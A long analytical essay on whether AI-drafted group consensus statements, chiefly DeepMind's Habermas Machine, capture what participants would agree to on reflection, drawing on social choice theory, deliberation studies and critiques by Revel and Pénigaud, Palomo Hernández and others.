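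These replies rule out some kinds of conformity, but not deference to the statement itself. The machine typically writes in the first person plural, so a member who reads "we believe the voting age should be 16" learns what the group supposedly thinks, and may give that more weight than several separate opinions. A member who has just endorsed the text may also want to stay consistent with it in the survey a few minutes later. People might not experience either influence as pressure.

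Tessler and colleagues tested a related explanation, that members moved towards the majority because they had read more statements on its side. Groups that saw a higher proportion of such statements did not move significantly further towards the majority (P = 0.37). The researchers conclude that the content of the statements, rather than mere exposure to the majority's view, caused the movement. But neither explanation fits this finding well. If statements persuade through their reasons, reading more statements that favour the majority should also move people further towards it. The test may be too coarse, because it records only which side of the group's median opinion a statement falls on and ignores how well it is argued.

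Goyal and colleagues propose looking for conformity in a different way, by checking whether people change places relative to one another. In the example below, five people rate "lower the voting age to 16" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

| Member | Before | After, moving in step | After, changing places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Beth | 6 | 6 | 7 |
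| Carl | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Dina | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Evan | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Group agreement rises from 20 to 40 in both cases, and both end with the same five ratings. When everyone keeps the same place in the order, the two opponents soften, which fits conformity or a drift back towards the average. When members switch places in the order, Evan comes to support the change and Carl turns against it, which looks more like people responding to arguments.

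Kendall's τ measures the difference as the share of pairs of people that keep their order minus the share that swap. The five members form ten pairs. When the group moves in step, all ten pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. When the members change places, five keep their order and five swap, so τ is 0.

In the two polls with Meta, Goyal and colleagues found that τ was lower among people who had deliberated than among controls on 69 of 71 questions and on 41 of 44. Deliberation therefore very consistently made people change places relative to one another, but the effect was small. For the typical question in 2022, τ was 0.25 after deliberation and 0.30 in the control group, so about 62% of pairs kept their order with deliberation and 65% without it. Reshuffling is also imperfect evidence of reasoning, because confusion would cause it too. Still, the same calculation for the Habermas Machine,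 with the opinion-exposure cohort as the control, would help show whether the eight-point rise came from people shifting together without changing their order.

Goyal and colleagues also looked directly for the influence of reasons. They used transcripts from a third deliberative poll, held in 2021 with 617 participants at American colleges. Language models scored 6,232 statements on how much the speaker supported the proposal, whether they gave examples or anecdotes, and how new the point was. A one-point increase in a group's average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a 1.6-point shift in opinion towards the proposal on an eleven-point scale. Among people who had said nothing on the topic, the shift was 1.2 points.

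Either conformity or reasons could explain those shifts. But the link between support and opinion change was stronger in groups whose members justified their views better, which we would not expect from conformity alone. The novelty of the points made no detectable difference. The study is observational, so briefing materials people read beforehand could have influenced both what they said and how their opinions changed. An anecdote can also persuade people without being a good reason.

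This modestly supports the idea that reasons help change people's views when they talk to each other. It applies only partly to the Habermas Machine, where members read one merged text and never hear anyone defend a view. A direct test would give some groups the usual statement and others a version that states the same position without the reasons. If both versions changed people's views equally, conformity or deference would be the better explanation. None of the seven evaluation experiments that Tessler and colleagues list made this comparison.

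### Agreement without expert evidence

Even if members respond to reasons, the reasons may be bad. Suppose a member of the voting-age group writes that most European countries already let 16-year-olds vote in national elections. The claim is false, but the draft repeats it, nobody checks it, and the two opponents change their minds. They have considered another member's reason in private, and the group has converged. The first three steps of the argument hold, but the final statement is probably further from what the group would agree to if it were better informed.

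The virtual citizens' assembly had no stage at which anyone could catch such an error. Support for reducing the prison population rose by fifteen points, but participants hadn't heard from anyone who had studied reoffending, sentencing or the cost of prisons. Expert evidence might have reversed the shift or left it unchanged.

Tessler and colleagues reply that other democratic processes share this weakness, and that citizens' assemblies rest on the principle that legitimate agreement can emerge from free and fair deliberation. This is a reasonable defence of the procedure's legitimacy, but legitimacy doesn't show that a result approximates reflective agreement. An election can be legitimate even if the voters would have chosen differently with better information.

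A more direct reply is that members inform one another. Five people together know more than any one of them, and Tessler and colleagues report that participants often said they had learned more about the issue and about other viewpoints. This supports the claim that the final statement is somewhat nearer to reflective agreement, at least on questions where ordinary experience is a good guide. Sharing information helps less when all five lack the same information or when one of them is confidently wrong.

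The remaining reply is that organisers can add what is missing. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues recommended using the machine only within a larger deliberative process. In their 2026 paper, they say that the original design deliberately set aside the quality of the information behind people's opinions, and they suggest several remedies. Before the group meets, an AI assistant could brief each participant using balanced material vetted by people, and could help participants test their assumptions. Participants could also challenge one another's factual claims, much as users of X add corrections to posts through Community Notes. The researchers warn that such an assistant might steer people towards predetermined conclusions or unfairly silence minority views. If these remedies worked, they would strengthen the argument for a later system, but the groups in the published experiments did not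 have them.

Better information would not always bring a group together. Participants in the two deliberative polls with Meta had the usual briefings and expert panels, yet Goyal and colleagues found that participants' opinions became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 4 of the 44 in 2023. These figures describe whole samples rather than groups of five, but they show that informed discussion can deepen a disagreement. On such questions, people who reflected further might have no shared position for a text to approximate.

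A defender can accept this and say that the statement should report the disagreement. Tessler and colleagues allow for statements of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". But because the machine selects drafts by predicted agreement, such a statement reaches the group only if the members seem likely to prefer it to one that plays down the disagreement.

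## The view that the text is what members find least objectionable now

A system trained on immediate approval can favour texts that play down disagreement, and a sceptic can argue that this is why members endorse its statements. People who disagree about specifics will often approve the same loose wording, so their approval doesn't show that they would still agree once the specifics were settled.

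Reflecting on a policy largely means settling specifics, such as who pays, when the change starts and who decides whether the conditions have been met. If the sceptic is right, members will stop supporting some of the statements that do best in the vote as soon as they think about them further.

### How loose wording wins

In the voting-age example, the group endorsed votes at 16 on condition that schools teach politics properly first, but didn't settle what "properly" means. It might mean one lesson a term, which schools could start next year, or a compulsory course with an exam, which would take a decade to introduce. The table gives invented ratings for the three versions on the usual seven-point scale.

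| Lower the voting age to 16 once schools... | Amir | Beth | Carl | Dina | Evan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teach politics properly | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| give one politics lesson a term | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| run a compulsory course with an exam | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

All five members at least somewhat agree with the loose version. Dina and Evan reject the version with one lesson a term, and the other three reject the version with an exam. Everyone answered honestly, but each took "properly" to mean what they would have meant by it.

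Loose wording can win even under the Schulze method, which favours majorities. Suppose each of the five members wants a different precise version and ranks it first. Each ranks the loose version second, because it leaves them a chance of getting their own way later, and ranks the other members' versions below that. Four of the five members therefore prefer the loose version to any one precise version, so it beats every rival head-to-head and wins, although it is nobody's first choice. If the reward model predicts these rankings correctly, one loose draft among the sixteen is enough, so the drafting model doesn't need a general tendency towards vagueness.

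The problem should grow with group size, because larger groups have a wider range of precise wordings to disagree about. Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance", but say the statements in their small groups were informative.

Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that the machine's statements are clear and informative. In their study, 155 outside raters judged them better on both counts than the human mediators' statements. But the mediators were not professionals, and a statement can be informative while leaving its most important word undefined.

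Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), who built the predecessor of the Habermas Machine, offer a stronger reply to the sceptic in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They sometimes left out one or two members' opinions when generating a statement, without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the result about half a point less on the seven-point scale than members whose opinions were included, though the two groups' ratings of its quality hardly differed. If the statements had been bland enough to suit anybody, leaving opinions out should not have affected agreement. Half a point is a modest gap, though, so much of the approval may still have come from wording that most people would accept.

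In about half of Bakker and colleagues' rounds, members began on different sides of the question. In 40.8% of these rounds, everyone at least somewhat agreed with a statement the main model had written. Some of these groups may have found a position they all held, and others may have approved a text that avoided what divided them. The ratings look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to write out the specifics that each statement left open and ask the same members to rate those.

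### Agreement without a shared theory

Leaving things open can also be a sensible way for people to live together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the result an incompletely theorized agreement. In law, according to *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995), the parties to a controversy try to agree on an outcome and a fairly narrow explanation for it. They don't need to agree on a fundamental principle, and when they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more particular.

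Amir, Beth and Carl could agree in this way to allow voting at 16 in local elections from 2030. Amir thinks anyone who pays tax should have a vote, Beth hopes people who start voting early will keep doing it, and Carl expects his party to benefit. If they first had to agree on a theory of who deserves the vote, they might never agree on the policy.

Sunstein defends such agreements as an important source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show one another respect. Evan can lose the argument about local elections without conceding that he is wrong about maturity. Sunstein made this claim mainly about law, but his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extend it to many other parts of social life, including democratic discussion. On this account, a group that endorses a text for five different reasons has achieved something valuable, and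 it would be a mistake to demand that its members agree on the reasons too.

However, his defence covers some kinds of loose agreement more fully than others. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular doctrines and practices. People need the first kind to write a constitution and the second to live under one. The 1995 article emphasises agreement on particulars.

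An agreement on particulars may survive reflection. If Beth learns that early voting doesn't become a habit, she may stop supporting the policy, but Amir and Carl still have their own reasons for it. An agreement on an abstraction is more fragile, because members who think it through have to choose between the versions that divided them. "Once schools teach politics properly" has this weakness, though it sounds like a practical condition.

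Abstract agreements work in constitutions partly because courts and legislatures later give them content, and people can publicly dispute those decisions. Five participants in an online experiment have no such institution. Whoever uses their statement will decide what "properly" means, and can cite the group's approval to support that decision. Bakker and colleagues warn about this sort of misuse, in which someone might present a consensus statement as unanimous when it wasn't, or use it to justify "otherwise unwarranted courses of action".

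Even an agreement on particulars gives little guidance beyond the case it settles. Suppose somebody asks whether 16-year-olds should also sit on juries. Amir's principle might support this, Beth's hope about voting habits has no bearing on it, and Carl doesn't care. The group never agreed on why 16-year-olds should vote, so a developer who trained an AI system on its statement about voting would have no basis for extending that statement to juries.

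### Majority rule, the lowest common denominator and vagueness

People who call a consensus text "watered down" may be making any of three complaints:

- **Majority rule:** the text gives most members what they want and overrides the rest.
- **Lowest common denominator:** the text contains only what nobody minds, and so proposes very little.
- **Vagueness:** the text uses words that members interpret differently.

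These complaints can conflict, because a text that overrides two people out of five can hardly be one that nobody minds. Adding ratings to the earlier example of an election between three statements helps show which complaint applies to the Habermas Machine. Suppose the three supporters of votes at 16 and the two opponents rate the statements as follows.

| Statement | Each supporter | Each opponent | Total | Lowest rating |
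|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lower the voting age to 16 | 7 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| B: improve civic education and review the voting age later | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| C: keep the voting age at 18 | 2 | 7 | 20 | 2 |

B has the highest total rating and the highest minimum rating, so a rule based on either would choose it. The Schulze method chooses A, because three members prefer A to B and the rankings don't record that the other two strongly disagree with A. B is the least objectionable of the three in the ordinary sense. The name of this view therefore misdescribes the Habermas Machine's voting rule, which will select a text that two-fifths of the group strongly reject if the other three-fifths slightly prefer it.

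But A can win the election only if the drafting model writes it, and all sixteen drafts may be versions of B. In that case the compromise comes from the drafting, and the vote only decides which version wins. The majority still has an advantage, because if some drafts schedule a review in two years and others in ten, the three supporters can outvote the two opponents on the timing.

How vague a text is is separate from how far it favours the majority. If B named the lessons and set the review for 2030, it would be precise but would still propose little. "Young people deserve a real say in elections" is vague, but the majority could easily use it as a mandate for A.

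Each complaint calls for a different remedy, and the remedy for one can make another worse. Someone worried about majority rule might replace the Schulze method with a rule that protects the least satisfied member. That would help Dina and Evan in this example, but it would also push the process further towards texts that nobody minds, which a drafting model can often produce by leaving out specifics.

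### How much weight the minority gets

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine favours the majority by measuring where each text stands between "yes" and "no". They used a sentence encoder, a model that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers (here 768 of them) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they encoded a sentence that agrees with the position and another that disagrees, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes." and its opposite. The line between these two points is the position axis. Projecting any other text onto the line gives its position:

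$$p(v) = \frac{(v-d)\cdot(a-d)}{\lVert a-d\rVert^2}$$

Here $v$ is the encoded text, $a$ is the encoded agreeing sentence and $d$ is the encoded disagreeing sentence. On this scale, the disagreeing sentence scores 0 and the agreeing one scores 1.

The researchers checked the method against the members' own ratings of the position. A member's rating correlated at 0.64 with the position of the opinion he or she wrote, so the positions account for about 41% of the variation in ratings. The method is accurate enough to compare averages over many groups but too rough to judge a single statement.

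They found that 96% of group statements fell within the range of their group's opinions. They then modelled each statement's position as a weighted average of the members' positions and estimated the minority weight, which is the sum of the weights of members in the minority. These members made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements, equal to their share, and 0.36 in the statements revised after critiques.

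To interpret these figures, suppose everyone in the majority holds one position and everyone in the minority holds another. A text that stated the majority's position would have a minority weight of 0, and one at the average of all members' positions would have a weight of 0.29. A text halfway between the two camps, which minimizes the distance to the furthest member, would have a weight of 0.5. After critiques, the statements had moved about a third of the way from the average to the halfway point.

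This is evidence against the charge of majority rule, at least for the typical statement, and it fits the least-objectionable view fairly well. The members with the most to object to wrote critiques, and the text moved towards them, even though members' own opinions drifted towards the majority over the whole session. But the estimate of 0.36 has a standard error of 0.03, so the move away from proportional weight could be anything from very small to nearly twice as large as estimated.

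Averages of this kind can also hide how a statement treats a particular group. If a machine copied out the opinion of one member chosen at random, all its statements would fall within the range of the group's opinions, and over many groups its minority weight would equal the minority's share. Tessler and colleagues report that the spread of positions shifted towards compromise as the process went on, which random copying would not produce. But individual statements do sometimes follow one person closely. Blair and Larson reprinted three of the machine-drafted statements from the published data, and two of them, on Britain's ties to Europe and on eating animals, each repeated most of a single participant's paragraph almost word for word.

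The position axis also can't show whether a statement met an objection or only mentioned it. Compare these two revisions for the voting-age group:

- We support votes at 16, although some of us worry that people of that age know too little about politics.
- We support votes at 16, but only after schools have taught a full course in politics.

Both would probably be closer to "no" than a plain statement of support would be, and would therefore raise the minority weight. The first only acknowledges Dina and Evan, while the second changes the policy. Most of that difference lies outside the position axis, in the part of the encoded text that the calculation leaves out.

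A statement from Bakker and colleagues' study shows how this can happen. Participants were asked whether to lower speed limits. One wanted to lower them to reduce pollution, tyre particles and road deaths. A second thought the limits were mainly fine, and a third was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones reduced and better enforced. The model drafted a statement that the current limits were appropriate, with proposals for stricter enforcement near schools and for educating people about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. The statement included the first participant's concern about pollution but not their proposal to lower the limits.

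Readers outside the groups found no special care for minorities either. The 155 outside raters thought the machine's statements captured the majority's perspective better than the human mediators' did, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues also call their position measure imperfect because common ground often involves new ideas and framings that go beyond combining the opinions people started with. For example, a condition about schools that nobody had suggested has no position on the axis.

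### Choosing by average or by lowest rating

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, have proposed several alternatives to electing one text by majority. Each changes how much the members' opinions count relative to one another, but still uses the opinions members held when they wrote them.

Bakker and colleagues replaced the election with a welfare function, a formula that turns the members' predicted agreement with a statement into one score for the group. Theirs has a setting, $\alpha$, for how much it penalises inequality:

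$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the predicted agreement scores of the $n$ members. When $\alpha$ is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, which economists call utilitarian welfare. As $\alpha$ grows, low scores count for more, until only the lowest score matters. This extreme is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how they treat the worst-off person. The formula doesn't work when $\alpha$ is 1, so the researchers instead take the $n$th root of the product of the scores, which gives Nash welfare.

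With the ratings in the earlier table, B wins at every $\alpha$. It always scores 5 because everyone rates it 5, while A scores 4.6 by the average, 3.2 by Nash welfare and 1 by the lowest rating, and C scores 4, 3.3 and 2. If the three supporters rated B at 4 instead, its average would fall to 4.4 and the utilitarian rule would choose A, but the Nash and Rawlsian rules would still choose B. A rule based on averages can therefore also choose the statement the majority prefers, when the majority has enough at stake.

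Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice. Their model chose statements under the utilitarian, Nash and Rawlsian rules, and members rated them all. No rule reliably produced a higher average rating or a higher minimum rating than the others. In the only statistically significant comparison, statements chosen for a high average rating (the utilitarian rule) had a higher minimum rating than statements chosen for a high minimum (the Rawlsian rule).

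The researchers suggest that choosing by the average already raised the lowest ratings, so the other rules had little left to improve. The drafts may also have been too similar for the choice of rule to matter, or the reward model may have been too inaccurate to identify the text that the least satisfied member would like best. If any of these explanations is right, changing the rule alone isn't a reliable way to protect minorities.

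More important for the question of reflective agreement, the formula uses only the scores it receives. If all five members learned that better civic education would take ten years to arrange, the supporters might lower their rating of B to 3 and the opponents might raise theirs to 6. Changing $\alpha$ can't account for that shift in advance. A Rawlsian rule protects whoever is least satisfied now, who may not be the person with the best-informed objection.

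### Several statements instead of one

A group that disagrees can also publish more than one statement. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) propose summarising many opinions in a short slate of statements that represents each sizeable body of opinion. They use a language model to predict, from a description of each participant's views, how much that person would like any new statement, and to write statements that suit particular subsets of participants. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) describe one such slate, with five statements meant to represent the US population's views on personalised chatbots.

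The standard of fairness comes from elections with several winners. If $n$ people are to have $k$ statements, any bloc of at least $n/k$ people who agree on something has a claim to one statement. Justified representation, the basic version of this idea, requires that if everyone in such a bloc would approve the same statement, at least one of them approves something on the slate. In the voting-age group, a slate of two guarantees representation only to blocs of three or more, since the threshold is 2.5 people. Dina and Evan are guaranteed representation only if the slate has three statements.

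Even then, a bland text can easily satisfy the requirement. If approval means a rating of 5 or more, everyone approves B, so a slate containing B meets the requirement without A or C. Fish and colleagues propose a stricter version, balanced justified representation, which takes account of how much people like a statement. It matches each participant to one statement, with roughly equal numbers matched to each. With three statements on the slate, matching B to both opponents would break the stricter requirement, because they rate B at 5 and would both give C a 7.

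Of the proposals from social choice theory, this does the most to reduce vagueness. No single text has to suit everyone, so there is less reason to leave out specifics, and a reader can see that the group is divided between A and C. The guarantee holds only if the language model perfectly predicts what people would like and writes the best possible statement for a subset of them. Fish and colleagues found that their model consistently wrote statements with high agreement, which is encouraging but not perfect.

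Publishing a slate also means giving up the claim that the group agrees. A slate shows more accurately how opinion divides today, which may be exactly what the organisers of a public consultation need. But it can't show whether the people behind A and C would move closer together or further apart after hearing evidence about what 16-year-olds know.

### Fairness in the choice of each word

Blair and Larson want the drafting to be fair as well as the vote, so they treat writing as a series of collective decisions, one for each token. A language model prompted with a participant's opinion represents that person. The higher the probability this model assigns to a possible next token, the more the participant counts as wanting it.

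Their mathematical guarantee covers a lottery over statements. Suppose the only options are A and C, each worth 1 to the members who want it and 0 to the others. Always choosing A gives nothing to the two members who want C. They make up two-fifths of the group, so they could reasonably claim two-fifths of the probability and get C 40% of the time. A lottery is in the ex-ante core if no subset of members could use its proportional share of the probability to make at least one of them better off and none worse off. Blair and Larson find such a lottery by maximising Nash welfare. If $q$ is the probability of A, they would maximise $q^3(1-q)^2$, which gives A a 60% chance and C a 40% chance.

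"Ex ante" means before the draw. After the draw, the group has either A or C, and at least two people have a text they don't want. The lottery divides influence fairly but doesn't produce a consensus, and Blair and Larson say they have no comparable guarantee for a single statement.

For single statements, they search for the text that best suits the worst-served participant. Their most successful method in the main test, beam search, extends several partial statements at once and keeps only the most promising at each step. They compared it with simpler methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine data. They scored each statement by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model prompted with a participant's opinion would be to produce that text. Each statement's score was the highest perplexity for any participant, so lower is better. In a follow-up test on five questions, Google's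 model Gemma wrote the statements. Gemma and Meta's model Llama scored them, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked the six methods on each participant's behalf.

| Method | Main test | Follow-up, scored by Gemma | Follow-up, scored by Llama | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best of several ordinary drafts | 6.35 (4 drafts) | 7.43 (50 drafts) | 7.58 (50 drafts) | 3.33 (50 drafts) |
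| Habermas Machine rebuilt from prompts | 9.67 | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

In the main test, the Habermas Machine scored much worse than beam search for the least satisfied participant, but beam search had optimised the same quantity that the researchers used to compare the methods. In the follow-up, choosing the best of fifty ordinary drafts did better than beam search on all three measures. Blair and Larson also note that the Habermas Machine may have scored badly because a different language model wrote its statements, making their wording less familiar to the model doing the scoring.

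Nobody asked the participants in these tests what they thought. Blair and Larson did check whether a prompted model's probabilities track people's ratings, using data from 42 people who had rated statements about abortion. They describe the correlation as still somewhat low, although it rose when they gave the model more of what each person had written.

One of their examples shows that a statement can score well without reflecting real agreement. Five people answered the question "Are we living in a golden age of democracy?", and two of them said yes. The beam search statement begins by denying that we are, contradicting both of them, yet it had the best score for the worst-served participant on this question. A second search method, which looks a few tokens ahead, produced a long paragraph concluding that the state of democracy is "complex and multifaceted", which all five could probably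 accept because it hardly answers the question.

The models that stand in for the participants are given only what each person wrote. They can't supply the evidence that would change someone's mind, and they forecast how a person would write today rather than what the person would think after a discussion. Blair and Larson recommend that, until researchers understand the method better, groups treat its output as material for further discussion and not as a binding decision. The participants would then reflect after the machine had drafted its statement.

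## The view that there is no single collective will to find

People may disagree about whether an endorsed statement approximates what the group would agree to on reflection or records only what members will tolerate today. Both sides can still assume that there is a fact about what the group would agree to on reflection, and differ only over how close the statement comes to it. Two arguments challenge the existence or importance of that fact. The indeterminacy argument is that a group has no will apart from the procedures people use to represent it, so there is nothing for the statement to approximate. The exchange argument is that agreement has worth only if people reach it by giving one another reasons, so it isn't enough for a machine to find the right text.

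Neither argument depends on the other. Someone could believe that there is exactly one position on the voting age that five people would agree to on reflection, and still think that the five have to reach it by arguing among themselves.

### A will that depends on the procedure

Revel and Pénigaud trace the hope of finding a collective will to the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. His "general will" was both the result of a majority vote under certain conditions and the decision each citizen would reach after due reflection. If the two always matched, a well-run vote would reveal what a group would agree to on reflection. Revel and Pénigaud think long political experience has displaced this hope, because people's values and interests conflict in ways that reasoning doesn't remove.

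They draw part of their case from social choice theory, describing seven voters whose rankings produce different winners under two familiar rules. The example also works with the earlier statements A (votes at 16), B (better civic education and a later review) and C (votes at 18). Four voters rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and one ranks them C, B, A.

If the statement with the most first choices wins, A wins with four. The Borda count instead gives a statement two points for each first place and one for each second, so B wins with 9 points, against 8 for A and 4 for C. Nobody has changed their mind between the two counts, and both results are defensible, since most of the group likes A best and nobody likes B least. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which would elect A. If its designers had chosen the Borda count, it would give these seven people B instead.

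Revel and Pénigaud also doubt that people bring fixed preferences to a vote. A secret ballot protects voters from coercion, while an open one makes them accountable for their choices. A head teacher might support lowering the voting age to 16 in private but oppose it in front of parents. Neither answer is obviously the real one, and whoever chooses the format affects which answer gets counted.

They still think a text can fail to represent a group. They call a good account of a group's views a "reasonable representation", and they expect it to reflect real changes in what people want. If all five members of the voting-age group turned against votes at 16 and the statement stayed the same, it would no longer represent them. A reasonable representation is also an interpretation of what people want, so it can be mistaken, and several different ones can be reasonable at once.

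### The discursive dilemma

A group's answer can also depend on which question it is asked. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied one such problem, the discursive dilemma. Suppose Farah, George and Hana all think the voting age should be lowered to 16 if, and only if, 16-year-olds understand politics well enough and would vote independently of their parents. They disagree about whether those conditions hold.

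| | Do 16-year-olds understand politics well enough? | Would they vote independently of their parents? | Should the voting age be 16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| George | Yes | No | No |
| Hana | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each person's are consistent. Each premise has the support of two of the three people, and all three agree that the premises together imply the conclusion, but two of them reject the conclusion.

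The result of a consultation therefore depends on how it collects opinions. On a platform where people vote on separate sentences, both premises would win, and a reader would infer from them that the group wants to lower the voting age to 16. In the Habermas Machine, members judge whole texts. Only Farah would agree with a draft that gave both premises and recommended the change, while George and Hana would agree with one that recommended keeping the voting age at 18.

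In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, treat all members equally, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. On questions linked like these three, no such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers for the group. The group has to give something up, usually by letting its votes on the premises decide the conclusion or by voting on the conclusion and ignoring the premises.

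This supports the indeterminacy argument but doesn't prove it. A critic could say that only the conclusion matters, and two people out of three plainly want to keep the voting age at 18. That reply runs into difficulty when someone needs the group's reasons as well as its verdict. An AI system trained on the two premises that the majority accepted would tend to favour votes at 16 in a mayoral election, while one trained on the verdict would tend to oppose them. The developer could defend either choice by pointing to a majority.

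The dilemma also disappears if the members come to agree about the premises. Evidence on how 16-year-olds vote might persuade George that they don't copy their parents, and Hana might learn that they know more than she thought. So the example is a reason to doubt that every group has a determinate will, but not a reason to think none does.

Some groups deal with the problem by committing themselves to one position. As Revel and Pénigaud note, List and Pettit think that bodies such as corporations, churches and unions can be agents in their own right, because they maintain a coherent account of what they stand for and others know what to expect from them. Revel and Pénigaud see something similar in citizens' assemblies, whose members may meet over several months, form bonds and claim joint authorship of their proposals. They don't expect this of people who contribute separately to an AI-written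 text. On this account, an organised group can have a single will, but its members form it by working together, so a drafting model can't find it beforehand.

### Guiding a public without binding it

Revel and Pénigaud compare a machine-drafted collective judgement to a compass, which helps people see where they might go, rather than a surveyor's fixed marker, which prescribes a single route. They want such texts to inform citizens and put pressure on officials, but not to determine the law.

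Indeterminacy alone can't justify that limit. An election also represents an indeterminate will, and its result depends on the voting rule, yet it binds everyone. Revel and Pénigaud raise this difficulty themselves, asking why a sophisticated AI process shouldn't replace the crude instrument of voting. They cite *Franchise*, a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a supercomputer briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country. They explain what would be wrong with that by appealing to other differences between a vote and a machine's judgement.

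One difference is that people can see how a vote works. Each voter fills in a ballot, and everyone knows that each ballot counts once. People can't see as clearly how a language model weighs their words, and Revel and Pénigaud doubt that anyone can give informed consent to rules they don't understand. The Habermas Machine is a mixed case, because group members cast real ballots on the last four drafts, but only after the machine has used predicted ballots to eliminate the other sixty.

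Citizens can also hold an official or a judge responsible for a decision, but they can't do the same with a language model, which can generate a plausible justification for almost any result. Revel and Pénigaud also worry about blind deference. If people came to regard a machine as wiser than themselves, nobody would feel qualified to contest its account of what they wanted. A government that claimed to have a perfect statement of the people's will could then dismiss its opponents by telling them that the statement expressed their will too.

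These reasons would count against making a draft binding even if a group did have a single will. Indeterminacy adds the narrower point that nobody should treat one endorsed draft as final when another defensible procedure might have produced a different one.

Revel and Pénigaud fit such drafts into Habermas's two-track account of democracy. In the informal track, people discover problems and arguments in cafés, unions, campaigns and newspapers without having to decide anything. In the formal track, parliaments, courts and government agencies turn public opinion into binding decisions and have to justify them publicly. A machine-drafted statement would belong in the informal track, as one more way for people to find out what they and others think.

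### Agreement through the exchange of reasons

Habermas is also the main source of the exchange argument. His discourse principle, from *Between Facts and Norms*, is that a norm is valid if and only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. He defined rational discourse as an attempt to reach an understanding about disputed claims, in which people are free to raise topics, information and reasons. The principle is a test of norms, not a prediction that a real discussion will end in agreement. It applies to everyone affected, which for the UK voting age means millions of people rather than a group of five.

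Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the developers misunderstood the role of agreement in Habermas's theory when they named the machine after him. He cites a 2022 article in which Habermas called consensus "unattainable". On this reading, participants have to be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their positions on one another. But a discussion can succeed without agreement. Its result is presumed rational, and people can always challenge it later.

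*Europe and its great enlightener. In memoriam Jürgen Habermas*, an obituary from the German philosophical society (DGPhil), gives a different reading of Habermas. It describes his discourse ethics as oriented towards consensus and contrasts him with Hannah Arendt, who thought consensus unsuitable for democracy. Both readings are partly right. Possible agreement is central to the discourse principle, which is a standard for judging norms, so the developers had some reason to associate his name with agreement. But he didn't offer the principle as a method for producing agreed texts.

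The German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported on 16 April 2025 that Habermas himself objected to the project. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), he told the paper that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently being used for promotion. Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025), which summarises the newspaper's investigation, adds that DeepMind had used the name without his approval or involvement.

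The main complaint, from Palomo Hernández and others, is that members never address one another. Suppose Dina writes that most 16-year-olds know too little about politics to vote. In a conversation, Amir could reply that many 50-year-olds know no more, and Dina would have to withdraw the point or explain why age matters. In the Habermas Machine, she might see his reply only as a clause in a draft, or not at all, and Amir would never learn what she thought of it.

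Revel and Pénigaud, who are more hopeful about these systems, accept this criticism. They explain that for Habermas, people's attitudes change through dealing with others and trying to justify a course of action to them, and conclude that "a mere addition of statements is no substitute for deliberation." In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra adds that people often come to understand each other's values through friction. He objects that the experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether members came to respect or trust those they disagreed with. Participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, which partly answers his objection, but someone can understand an opponent's view without gaining respect for the opponent.

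In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but raises problems about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and its implicit rationality. The discourse principle suggests a test for each. Did the members agree because of reasons they could defend to one another? Could everyone affected have taken part, including the 16-year-olds? Did better arguments change people's minds, or did the system select wording that it predicted they would accept? A high rating for the final statement is not enough to answer any of these questions.

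Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine takes people's preferences as given and tries to satisfy them, when deliberation should help people decide what their preferences ought to be. His description of the designers as maximising the group's average expected agreement fits the 2022 predecessor better. Members' preferences also didn't stay fixed, since their positions moved closer together during the sessions. But he attributes such changes to the machine presenting a potential agreement, not to argument between members. The experiments can't rule this out, because members who only read one another's opinions did not converge, and Tessler and colleagues had no comparison group whose members talked.

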